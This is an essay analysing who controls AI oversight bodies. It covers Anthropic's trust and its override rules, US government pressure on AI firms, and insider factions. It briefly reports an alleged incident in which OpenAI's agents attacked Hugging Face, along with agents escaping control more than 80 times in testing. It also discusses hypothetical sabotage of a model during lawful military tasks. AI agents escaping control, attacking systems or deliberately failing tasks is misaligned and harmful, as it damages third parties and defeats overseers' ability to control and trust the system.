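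Anthropic warned public investors in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. Each founder also owns and can vote about 240 million Class A shares, and Dario Amodei has irrevocable rights to vote the shares held by two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

Unlike the trustees, the founders also have a large financial interest. At the offer price, 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave about $4 billion.

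### The trustees and their directors

In late October 2026 the trust had four members and one empty seat. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on security. Anthropic says the trust should include expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four is known mainly for AI safety work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

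The trustees change quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment in January, and he left about seven months later for a job at the company. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half of the trustees in late October had served for less than five months. New trustees depend more on colleagues and the company to explain how Anthropic works, but they have also had less time to grow close to its managers.

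The trust had also left one of its board seats empty. Jay Kreps, a technology executive, resigned in May, and loops found that the trust had not replaced him by early October. The trust's three remaining directors were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. A captor might benefit from such a vacancy, since it weakens the trust's hold on the board without anyone having to influence a trustee.

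The trust that protects Anthropic from investors has also increased the founders' influence over appointments. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from needing an independent committee for nominations and corporate governance. Anthropic used the exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The trust still elects its own four directors, so her place on the committee doesn't give the founders control of those seats.

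Once the Class F share expires, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. An outsider trying to take over the board would then need more than one election to win a majority. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left. Until then it shares power with them, so it matters who can override the trust.

### Who can override the trust

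An override is a rule that lets others reverse, amend or dissolve an oversight body without its consent. Accounts of Anthropic's override differ, partly because the company has changed its rules several times.

In 2023, lawyers who had advised Anthropic wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They called this a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions. A critical post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, quotes their description alongside a similar statement by Anthropic. Neither the lawyers nor Anthropic gave the size of the supermajority in these statements.

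Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries, describes an earlier version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the company's basic legal document. It says that from November 2025, changing the provisions about the trust required either 85% of the voting power or the approval of a group that included holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock. The Financial Times also reported a threshold of 85% before the flotation. That figure is consistent with the 2023 account, since 85% is a supermajority, but it leaves out the route through the founders.

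Anthropic amended the certificate again in September 2026. In the new version, loops found nothing that would let other stockholders override the trust. The Class T share could become an ordinary share only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. The trust agreement was still secret, and loops concluded that any way to dissolve the trust must be in it. Rijo reported that Anthropic published the agreement as an exhibit to its filing on 26 October.

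After reading that filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This would explain why employees have a separate class of share. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan for employees to cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) says that Class E shares carry votes on specified protections. If the founders decide this question as they decide others, four of them could approve an override on the founders' behalf, but the employees would also have to approve it.

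Even if the threshold for overriding the trust had stayed at 85% of general votes, the flotation would have changed who could use the override. All the Class A holders together have at most 49.9% of the votes, so outside investors could never reach 85% without the founders. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, some of which they own. The override, which one could call a protection for investors before the flotation, would now mostly belong to people who work at Anthropic.

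Anthropic employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a competitor, according to Rijo. This keeps a rival from gaining votes by hiring them. It also means the employees who vote on overriding the trust are mostly people who still want to work for the company it oversees.

Anthropic would still have a public purpose if the trust were removed. Reuters reported that the directors would have to follow the provisions on public benefit even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T share. But a purpose this broad has little effect unless someone is willing and able to enforce it.

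A trust set up for a purpose has no ordinary beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected their duties, so somebody else needs the right to enforce it. According to the 2023 description, Anthropic's trust gave that right to the company and to stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. They are the ones most likely to be pleased if the trustees are too lenient.

### Whether guardians need a "kill switch"

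Fried and Reiter think guardians whom investors cannot dismiss are risky. A company can reward its managers for profit, but it cannot easily reward guardians for serving humanity, because nobody can measure how well they do it. These guardians, whom Fried and Reiter call "agents without principals", therefore have neither a boss nor a useful incentive.

Other scholars mostly worry that such guardians will do too little, because they may give way to the investors, partners and shareholding staff the company needs. Fried and Reiter accept this danger but argue that guardians may also do too much. At Ben & Jerry's, in their account, the directors hurt Unilever's investors and ended up with permanent sales in Israel, the opposite of what they wanted. At OpenAI, the board put the whole company at risk without getting rid of Altman, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left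 for new ventures.

Fried and Reiter propose a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians. They suggest that Anthropic may have avoided a similar crisis because it had a kill switch. This part of their argument is weak, because many companies avoid such crises and Anthropic's trustees may never have wanted something that investors would not accept. Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, before Anthropic published the terms. Fried had also given expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to one of the disputes they discuss.

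The history of Ben & Jerry's supports the investors' case for a power to dismiss directors better than it supports the mission's case. If Unilever had held that power in 2021, its investors would have avoided an expensive public fight, but the ice cream would still have stayed on sale in Israel and the directors would have been no closer to their goal. One could equally conclude that the directors needed control over the licence.

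*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* makes the opposite complaint, that the trustees may have no real power if stockholders can change the trust whenever the trustees seriously displease them. When critics first made this argument, outsiders could not properly judge it because Anthropic had not published how much stockholder support a change required. The trust would be much weaker if a few large investors could change it themselves than if nearly every stockholder had to agree.

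The power to override trustees can limit them even if nobody ever uses it. Suppose the trustees think that delaying a model would do 10 units of good, and that preserving the trust for later decisions is worth 50. If the founders and employees override them, they lose both the delay and the trust. If the probability of an override is q, insisting on the delay is worthwhile only if 10(1 − q) is greater than 50q, which means q must be below one sixth. Trustees who saw a 20% chance of an override would therefore not insist. Outsiders might then take the lack of overrides as evidence that the trust is independent.

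The argument depends on how valuable the trust's future is. If the trustees believed that a model could cause a catastrophe, a delay might be worth 500 units, and they should insist on it unless the chance of an override was above about 91%. The power to override the trustees therefore weakens the trust most in ordinary disputes, where they want to save their authority for something more important. Saving it may be reasonable, but trustees can always tell themselves that the important case is still to come.

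An override can also defend against capture. A captor who won over three trustees could replace most of Anthropic's board, and without an override nobody inside the company could reverse the change. This defence works only if the people who hold the override are not themselves the captors. Founders and employees are well placed to resist a government or rival that has captured the trust, but not to protect the trust from pressure by Anthropic itself.

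Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can achieve much for society, because competitors without guardians will rush to take the business these companies turn down. That makes a delay less valuable in some cases, but if Anthropic's model has a dangerous capability that its rivals' models lack, a few months' delay still gives people time to prepare, no matter what the rivals do next.

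### If the trust wanted to delay a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model they expect to earn $1 billion a month, but the trustees want three more months of safety tests. The delay would cost about $3 billion in revenue.

The trustees cannot order a delay. Under the prospectus, as Popular AI points out, they have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they have to work through the board. They can advise the company to wait and ask their directors to propose a delay. The directors don't have to agree, because each owes a duty to the company and has to decide individually how to balance profit against its public purpose.

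A majority of seven directors is four, so the trust needs the votes of all four of its directors if the other three oppose it. If one of its seats is empty, the vote could tie at three to three. Under the rules before the company went public, the chief executive would have broken that tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees should therefore first fill any vacancy, which they can do without asking the founders.

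If one of their directors refuses to support the delay, the trustees can remove that director and elect another by majority vote, which takes three trustees whether the trust has four members or five. But finding a suitable replacement may take weeks, and the new director will want to read the evidence before voting. Managers who knew of the trustees' plan could release the model in the meantime. The trust has a right to advance notice of only certain actions, so the trustees might not know that they had to hurry.

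Once four directors vote for the delay, the board can instruct the chief executive to wait and dismiss him if he refuses. The table shows who could still prevent or shorten the delay.

| Who | How | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| One of the trust's directors | By voting with the founders' directors | The trust can replace the director |
| The founders alone | By persuading directors, or threatening to resign | The Class F share has no vote on the trust's directors |
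| The founders with the employees | By overriding the trust | They must agree with each other, and a vote takes time |
| Public investors | By selling shares or suing the directors | They cannot win a vote, and the directors have wide discretion |
| Suppliers that also finance Anthropic | By withholding money that depends on revenue | Their contracts limit when they can do so, and Anthropic has a lot of cash |

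Investors would probably find it hard to win in court. Under Delaware law, stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over the balance its directors strike if the stockholders own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 Anthropic shares, so many funds could bring a case. But directors generally meet this duty if they are informed and disinterested and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. A decision to spend three months testing a potentially dangerous model would very likely meet that standard.

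Financial pressure looks weaker than it was at OpenAI in 2023. Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, so a delay might cost Anthropic some of that funding as well as sales. But only $10 billion remained available under Google's agreement after the flotation, Zinner reported. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the flotation, although the company had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Anthropic could afford to lose $3 billion once, but it could not keep turning down that much revenue indefinitely.

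The founders and employees remain the most serious obstacle. Employees would have to decide whether a three-month delay justified overriding the body that Anthropic advertises as a guarantee of its mission, and many might refuse. A formal vote might also take longer than the tests. The founders would do better to threaten a vote early and hope that the trustees settled for a three-week delay.

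## Pressure from governments

A government has powers over an AI company that no investor or employee has. It can bar the company from public contracts, block the release of a model, dismiss officials who oversee the industry and take the company to court. Officials can use these powers to hold the company accountable or to capture the bodies that oversee it.

In 2026, governments mostly put pressure on whole companies, and there is no public evidence that officials privately pressured a trustee or a safety committee. But if an oversight body made its company take a decision the government disliked, the company would face the same penalties, and the body would have to judge whether the decision justified them.

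### Contracts and blacklisting

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these facts, most of which neither side disputes.

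On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would have to consider Claude both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without.

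Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth's announcement meant that refusing could cost Anthropic far more than its Pentagon agreement was worth. Anthropic told a court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A board that would give up one customer on principle may still give in if it would also lose all of that customer's suppliers.

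The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memo by under secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law, had become hostile in the press, and had questioned the use of Claude in an operation that its contract allowed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

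Some of the government's worry was reasonable, because a commander needs to know that software will still work tomorrow. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May the government's lawyer told judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. She found that Anthropic couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract, and officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin thought none of this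 was consistent with a real fear of sabotage. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but not that it could impose such broad penalties on one it had rejected.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in Lin's case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, while the law before the appeals court covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" and "deny" as not requiring bad intent. Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but it shaped each new version in training, and the Pentagon would eventually need new versions.

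The courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its opinions, whereas the appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, also reports the majority's finding that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

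Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for deceptive and subversive acts, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree or risk the label too. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

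Suppose a safety committee approves a model on condition that no customer uses it to control weapons. The company would put that condition in its contracts, and under the majority's reading, an honest condition could be enough for the government to exclude the company from its supply chain.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that the executive had won. Those cases are encouraging for Anthropic, but three is a short record.

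Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite the government's pressure, which may have had more effect on other companies. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic, and within hours of the break OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon.

### Control over releases

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls, which normally restrict what companies can sell abroad, to force Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market (Lee 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the order as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. To comply with such a ban, a company that can't easily check every user's nationality may have to withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

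The government acted because of security fears, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). That is a serious reason, and a safety committee might have wanted the same delay. Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the resulting system arbitrary, because officials stepped in after the release and without settled criteria.

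Anthropic was suing the government when the administration made it reverse a release, but the administration's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later is evidence that the motive wasn't revenge. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". The administration was apparently willing to restrict a company it was not fighting in court, although it asked OpenAI to limit a release rather than reverse one.

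The system for testing models before release is officially voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days early, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the president could not have required licences without a statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt.

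The June withdrawal suggests why companies might cooperate anyway. Suppose early testing delays a model and costs the company $50 million, while a forced withdrawal would cost $500 million. Cooperating is then cheaper if the company thinks refusing would raise the chance of a withdrawal by more than 10 percentage points. It may cooperate even if it expects to win in court, because few lawsuits finish within the 19 days that the Anthropic withdrawal lasted. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the arrangement is licensing in practice.

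The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether officials are applying the same rules to every company, or whether a particular request is related to safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, says an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions. It might first ask for safety information and later for changes to what a model is allowed to output. It could also tell a company whom it would like on the board.

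A safety committee can still be more cautious than a government that can only block releases. But a government that can compel a company to supply a model without restrictions, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act, can overrule a committee that has said no.

### Who will instruct the White House's auditors

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

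Under these deadlines, companies must choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply, so they can't easily choose them for the skills the work will need. An auditor who helps a company prepare in January may also end up judging their own advice in February.

If companies hire the auditors, they will presumably also choose and pay them, as polluting plants in Gujarat did under a system that produced many false reports.

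The government could choose the auditors instead, but this would give it a new way to influence the companies. Auditors with access to internal systems learn which models are nearly ready, which staff disagree with management and where the company may have broken a rule. An administration in a dispute with one of the six companies would find this useful. It could also steer the audits towards its own priorities, for example by having auditors check whether a model refuses military requests rather than whether it deceives its users.

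Who writes the auditors' instructions may matter more than who picks the auditors. An honest auditor told to check that a safety team exists will report that it does, but that reveals very little about whether the team can stop anything. Who reads the report first also matters. If it goes only to management, the safety committee may learn of a problem no sooner than it would have without an audit. Sending it to the committee and the government at the same time prevents either from hiding it from the other.

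The companies agreed to the Accord, so it avoids the legal fights that surround blacklisting. But a voluntary promise gives a court little to enforce, and in practice the administration may decide which companies have kept their promises. The six companies were also not entirely free to refuse, since the government had blacklisted one of them in February.

### Changing the mandate of a government office

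Governments have the most direct control over their own evaluators. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people build chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start, so its work may not have changed much.

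Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. In June the Commerce Department renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in the announcement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center kept its work on dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but was also told to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. Because the center now both tests American models and defends them abroad, it has a reason to withhold findings that foreign regulators could cite.

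Neither change fits the usual definition of capture, because ministers are entitled to set the priorities of offices inside their own departments and both governments announced what they were doing. But a government that can rewrite a body's mandate can change what the body does without asking it to depart from that mandate. Even if the staff follow their new instructions faithfully, the public will stop getting answers to questions covered only by the old mandate. Companies and boards that rely on a government's evaluations should therefore check what the office still tests for, since it may drop some tests while keeping its name and continuing to give its approval.

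### Dismissing officials

Legislators often try to protect overseers from this kind of control by giving them fixed terms and limiting the reasons for dismissing them. That protection became much weaker in the United States in June 2026.

The Federal Trade Commission enforces competition and consumer law, and by statute a president could fire its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired a commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, without alleging any of these, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. The dismissal letter said that keeping her was inconsistent with the administration's priorities and, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), relied on the president's constitutional powers. A lower court ruled for Slaughter because *Humphrey's Executor*, a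 unanimous 1935 Supreme Court decision, had upheld the same protection.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. It held that Congress can't protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal at will, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*. But the Court refused to let Trump fire a member of the Federal Reserve's board, the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports.

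The ruling changes little for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was already inside a department and had no such protection, but it matters more for plans to create a new AI regulator. A federal commission that could license models or order a shutdown would almost certainly exercise executive power, so a president could dismiss its members for refusing a request. Congress could try to copy whatever sets the Federal Reserve apart, but nobody knows whether the courts would accept the comparison. It is less clear whether the ruling would apply to a body that only tested models and published the results. It does not apply to private boards and trusts.

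The democratic argument for the Court's rule is that voters can punish a president whose regulator does a bad job, but have no way to punish a commissioner the president can't remove. Many people who worry about presidents would worry just as much about a powerful AI commission with no superior. But the rule also lets a president influence commissioners without dismissing any of them.

An international body would not be subject to American constitutional law, but the United States could still influence it. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects countries for compliance with the treaty banning those weapons. Its member states had reappointed him unanimously for a term running to 2005. In 2002 the United States, which paid about a fifth of the budget, campaigned to remove him. It accused him of mismanaging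 the organisation, confronting its members and seeking inappropriate roles for it.

Bustani believed the real reason was Iraq. He had been trying to persuade its government to join the treaty, which would have brought in his inspectors and might have weakened the American case for war. John Bolton, the American official who led the campaign, denied this and said Bustani was incompetent.

In April 2002 a special session of the member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The motion needed two thirds of the votes cast for or against, and it got 87%, although just under half of the 98 states taking part supported it. A state that disliked the dismissal but did not want to offend the United States could abstain, which made it easier for the United States to get the majority it needed.

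Bustani took the case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In Judgment 2232, of July 2003, the tribunal set aside his dismissal and awarded him damages. It said that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that letting member states end the term at their discretion would leave officials vulnerable to political pressure. It did not need to decide whether he was dismissed because of Iraq. By the time it ruled, another director-general had been in office for about a year and the invasion of Iraq had already happened.

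A stewardship council set up by treaty would face the same difficulty. A tribunal could award damages to council members who were unlawfully dismissed, but the state that arranged the dismissal might think it worth the damages. The ruling would help the council only if members kept their seats until the tribunal decided the case.

### Accountability through the courts

A lawsuit is a slower way for a government to put pressure on an oversight body, and the government has to persuade a court it doesn't control. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company over the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, without the monitoring it had promised the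 public.

Bonta alleges in the complaint that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. He is suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and wants the court to penalize OpenAI and order it to fix the problem. OpenAI can contest each of these allegations before a judge.

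The complaint treats the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI". If that treatment survives in court, the Foundation's directors can't easily say that safety failures were the company's responsibility alone. They would have good reason to ask for every incident report. They might also ask their lawyers to keep awkward questions out of the minutes, which would make the board harder for anyone else to oversee.

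Governments can also use lawsuits to capture an oversight body. An attorney general could bring a weak case, rely on the cost and embarrassment to force a settlement, and use the settlement to get a say over who sits on the board. The same office already holds OpenAI to its promises in the 2025 memorandum, so it has more influence over the company than most litigants. But a company that believes it is in the right can refuse to settle and make the attorney general prove the case in public, an option OpenAI did not have when the administration asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

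### Telling lawful control from capture

Four questions help distinguish ordinary government control from capture. Did the government give public reasons for its decision that others could check? Did it have the legal authority to act? Could a court review the decision in time to make a difference? Did the decision help or hinder the body in carrying out its mandate?

| Case | Public reasons | Legal authority | Court review | Relation to the mandate |
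|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting of Anthropic | Yes, but a court found that the government's conduct contradicted them | No under one law, yes under another | Yes, but the first final ruling took six months | Pushed Anthropic to drop limits it considered essential to its purpose |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Security, with little detail | Export-control law | None before the models returned | Could fit a safety mandate |
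| Testing framework | The order is public, the framework is not | Consent; no licensing statute | Difficult, since companies formally agree | Depends on what officials ask for |
| White House Accord | Yes | Consent | Little to enforce | Helpful if the auditors are independent |
| New mandates for the US and UK institutes | Yes | Yes | Very limited | Changed the mandate itself |
| Dismissal of Slaughter | Only the administration's priorities | Yes, once the Court overruled its precedent | Yes, after 15 months | The letter alleged no failure in her duties |
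| Dismissal of Bustani | Yes, but disputed | No, according to the tribunal | Yes, but too late | Weakened the independence that his office required |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Yes, in detail | Yes, if the court accepts the claims | Before any penalty | Would hold OpenAI to its promises on safety |

The last column determines whether a case is capture, and the other three indicate how likely anyone is to notice and correct it. A government could give reasons, follow the law and win in court while pushing a safety committee into approving something dangerous. Conversely, officials may break a procedure in a hurry to stop a release that the committee should never have allowed.

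By these standards, Bustani's dismissal is the strongest case. A tribunal found it unlawful, and it damaged the independence of the whole organisation, although the motive remains in dispute. The blacklisting of Anthropic comes next, but it was only an attempt, because the company did not give in. One could also argue that helping to defend a democracy serves humanity's long-term benefit better than Anthropic's restrictions do. The California suit looks most like ordinary accountability. The testing framework is the hardest to classify, and would be much easier to classify if the administration published the text.

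### Where defying an elected government is open to challenge

Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The appeals court majority made the same point more calmly, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. The public does not elect Anthropic's directors, and the company's trustees choose their own successors.

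Anthropic had a fairly good answer in this dispute. It stated its terms openly, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth said he had many others to choose from. Declining to sell something is far from a veto, because the government can still buy it elsewhere.

That answer weakens as a company's AI improves relative to its rivals', and it would fail if no other supplier could do the job, because the company would no longer be just another seller. Suppose a country could not defend its power grid without one company's model. Trustees who threatened to withhold the model would then be making defence policy for the whole country, and voters could not remove them.

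Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons is easier to defend than its restriction on surveillance. It rests largely on a technical judgement that Claude makes too many mistakes, and a developer usually knows more about that than its customer. The surveillance restriction rests partly on the view that the law has fallen behind the technology. That may well be true, but legislators normally decide what the law should allow. Anthropic could reply that any supplier may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, and that Congress can still settle the matter by statute.

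Resistance is much harder to justify once it becomes secret or continues after a court has ruled. A company that quietly trained a model to fail at lawful military tasks, or cut off service in the middle of an operation to win an argument, would be doing what Michael feared in the memo. An oversight body that approved such conduct would be putting its own judgement above both the law and the government, and officials would be right to use their powers to stop it.

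## Factions inside AI companies

A faction inside a company can steer the company's oversight body without any of a government's powers. Members of the faction may already prepare the body's meetings, write its briefings and know people who could fill its empty seats. They may also believe they are protecting the company.

### How insiders gain control of a body

Whoever sets the agenda can sometimes decide the result without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a safety committee of three must choose between releasing a model, releasing it with limits and delaying it. Member C ranks release with limits last because the limits might give the public false confidence.

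| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release | Limits | Delay |
| B | Limits | Delay | Release |
| C | Delay | Release | Limits |

The chair of a committee can sometimes decide the outcome by choosing the order of votes. Suppose two of three members prefer release to limits, two prefer limits to delay, and two prefer delay to release. A chair who wants release can hold the vote between limits and delay first, so that limits wins and then loses to release. A chair who wants delay can start with release against limits, so that release wins and then loses to delay. Members who expect this can vote tactically, and most disagreements don't form a cycle like this. But a chair can also keep a question off the agenda, which works whatever the members prefer.

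Insiders can also control what each member hears. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in May 2026 that she worried about Sam Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She also testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal department had cleared a model to skip a safety review (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Altman denies being dishonest. If Murati is right, the statement would have been hard to catch, because people who hear that the lawyers have approved a plan rarely check with the lawyers. Directors with other jobs are even less likely to ask staff what they were told.

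When a seat falls vacant, the person who draws up the shortlist has much of the power over who fills it. If a faction's allies make up a third of the qualified candidates, a shortlist of three could consist entirely of allies. Whichever candidate the other members then chose would be an ally.

Colleagues may stop consulting a member who disagrees, or may not support that member's reappointment. Staff who brief the body can lose their jobs. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 thought the company's statements about them had discouraged open disagreement. A body may therefore look united because people with doubts have stopped voicing them.

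### Michels and the rule of insiders

The German-born sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that all large organisations come under the control of a few insiders. He concentrated on Europe's socialist parties, including the German one he had belonged to, because they were supposed to be the most democratic. Thousands of members can't run a party by meeting and voting on everything, so they delegate the work to full-time leaders. The leaders learn the procedures, control the party's newspapers and money, and become hard to replace, while most members lose interest. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

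An oversight body is already a small group, so Michels's argument applies best to its relationship with management. Trustees who meet occasionally resemble his ordinary party members, while founders and executives resemble his full-time officials. Even trustees with every legal power may depend on managers to tell them when to use it.

The evidence supports a tendency rather than an iron law. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union in which two permanent parties competed for office and members often voted leaders out. This one case refutes an iron law, though few other unions worked this way.

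Michels's argument also doesn't show that insiders govern badly. Control by insiders isn't always capture, because an experienced executive may serve the mission better than a trustee who knows little about AI.

### Founders, staff and their motives

Founders often have more influence than other managers because many staff and directors joined the company because of them. They can use this influence to weaken oversight or to protect the mission from investors. Anthropic's founders also have lasting voting power, so outsiders would struggle to correct them if their aims changed.

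Staff may act to defend the mission or their own shares, and the two motives are hard to separate. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI and that his stake was then worth about $7 billion. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time, so he owned about 0.8% of it. The same fraction would have been worth roughly $700 million in November 2023.

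Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman even though he had a large stake in OpenAI to lose, so money probably didn't decide that vote. His motive for changing sides a few days later is less clear, because OpenAI's collapse would have destroyed both his stake and its mission.

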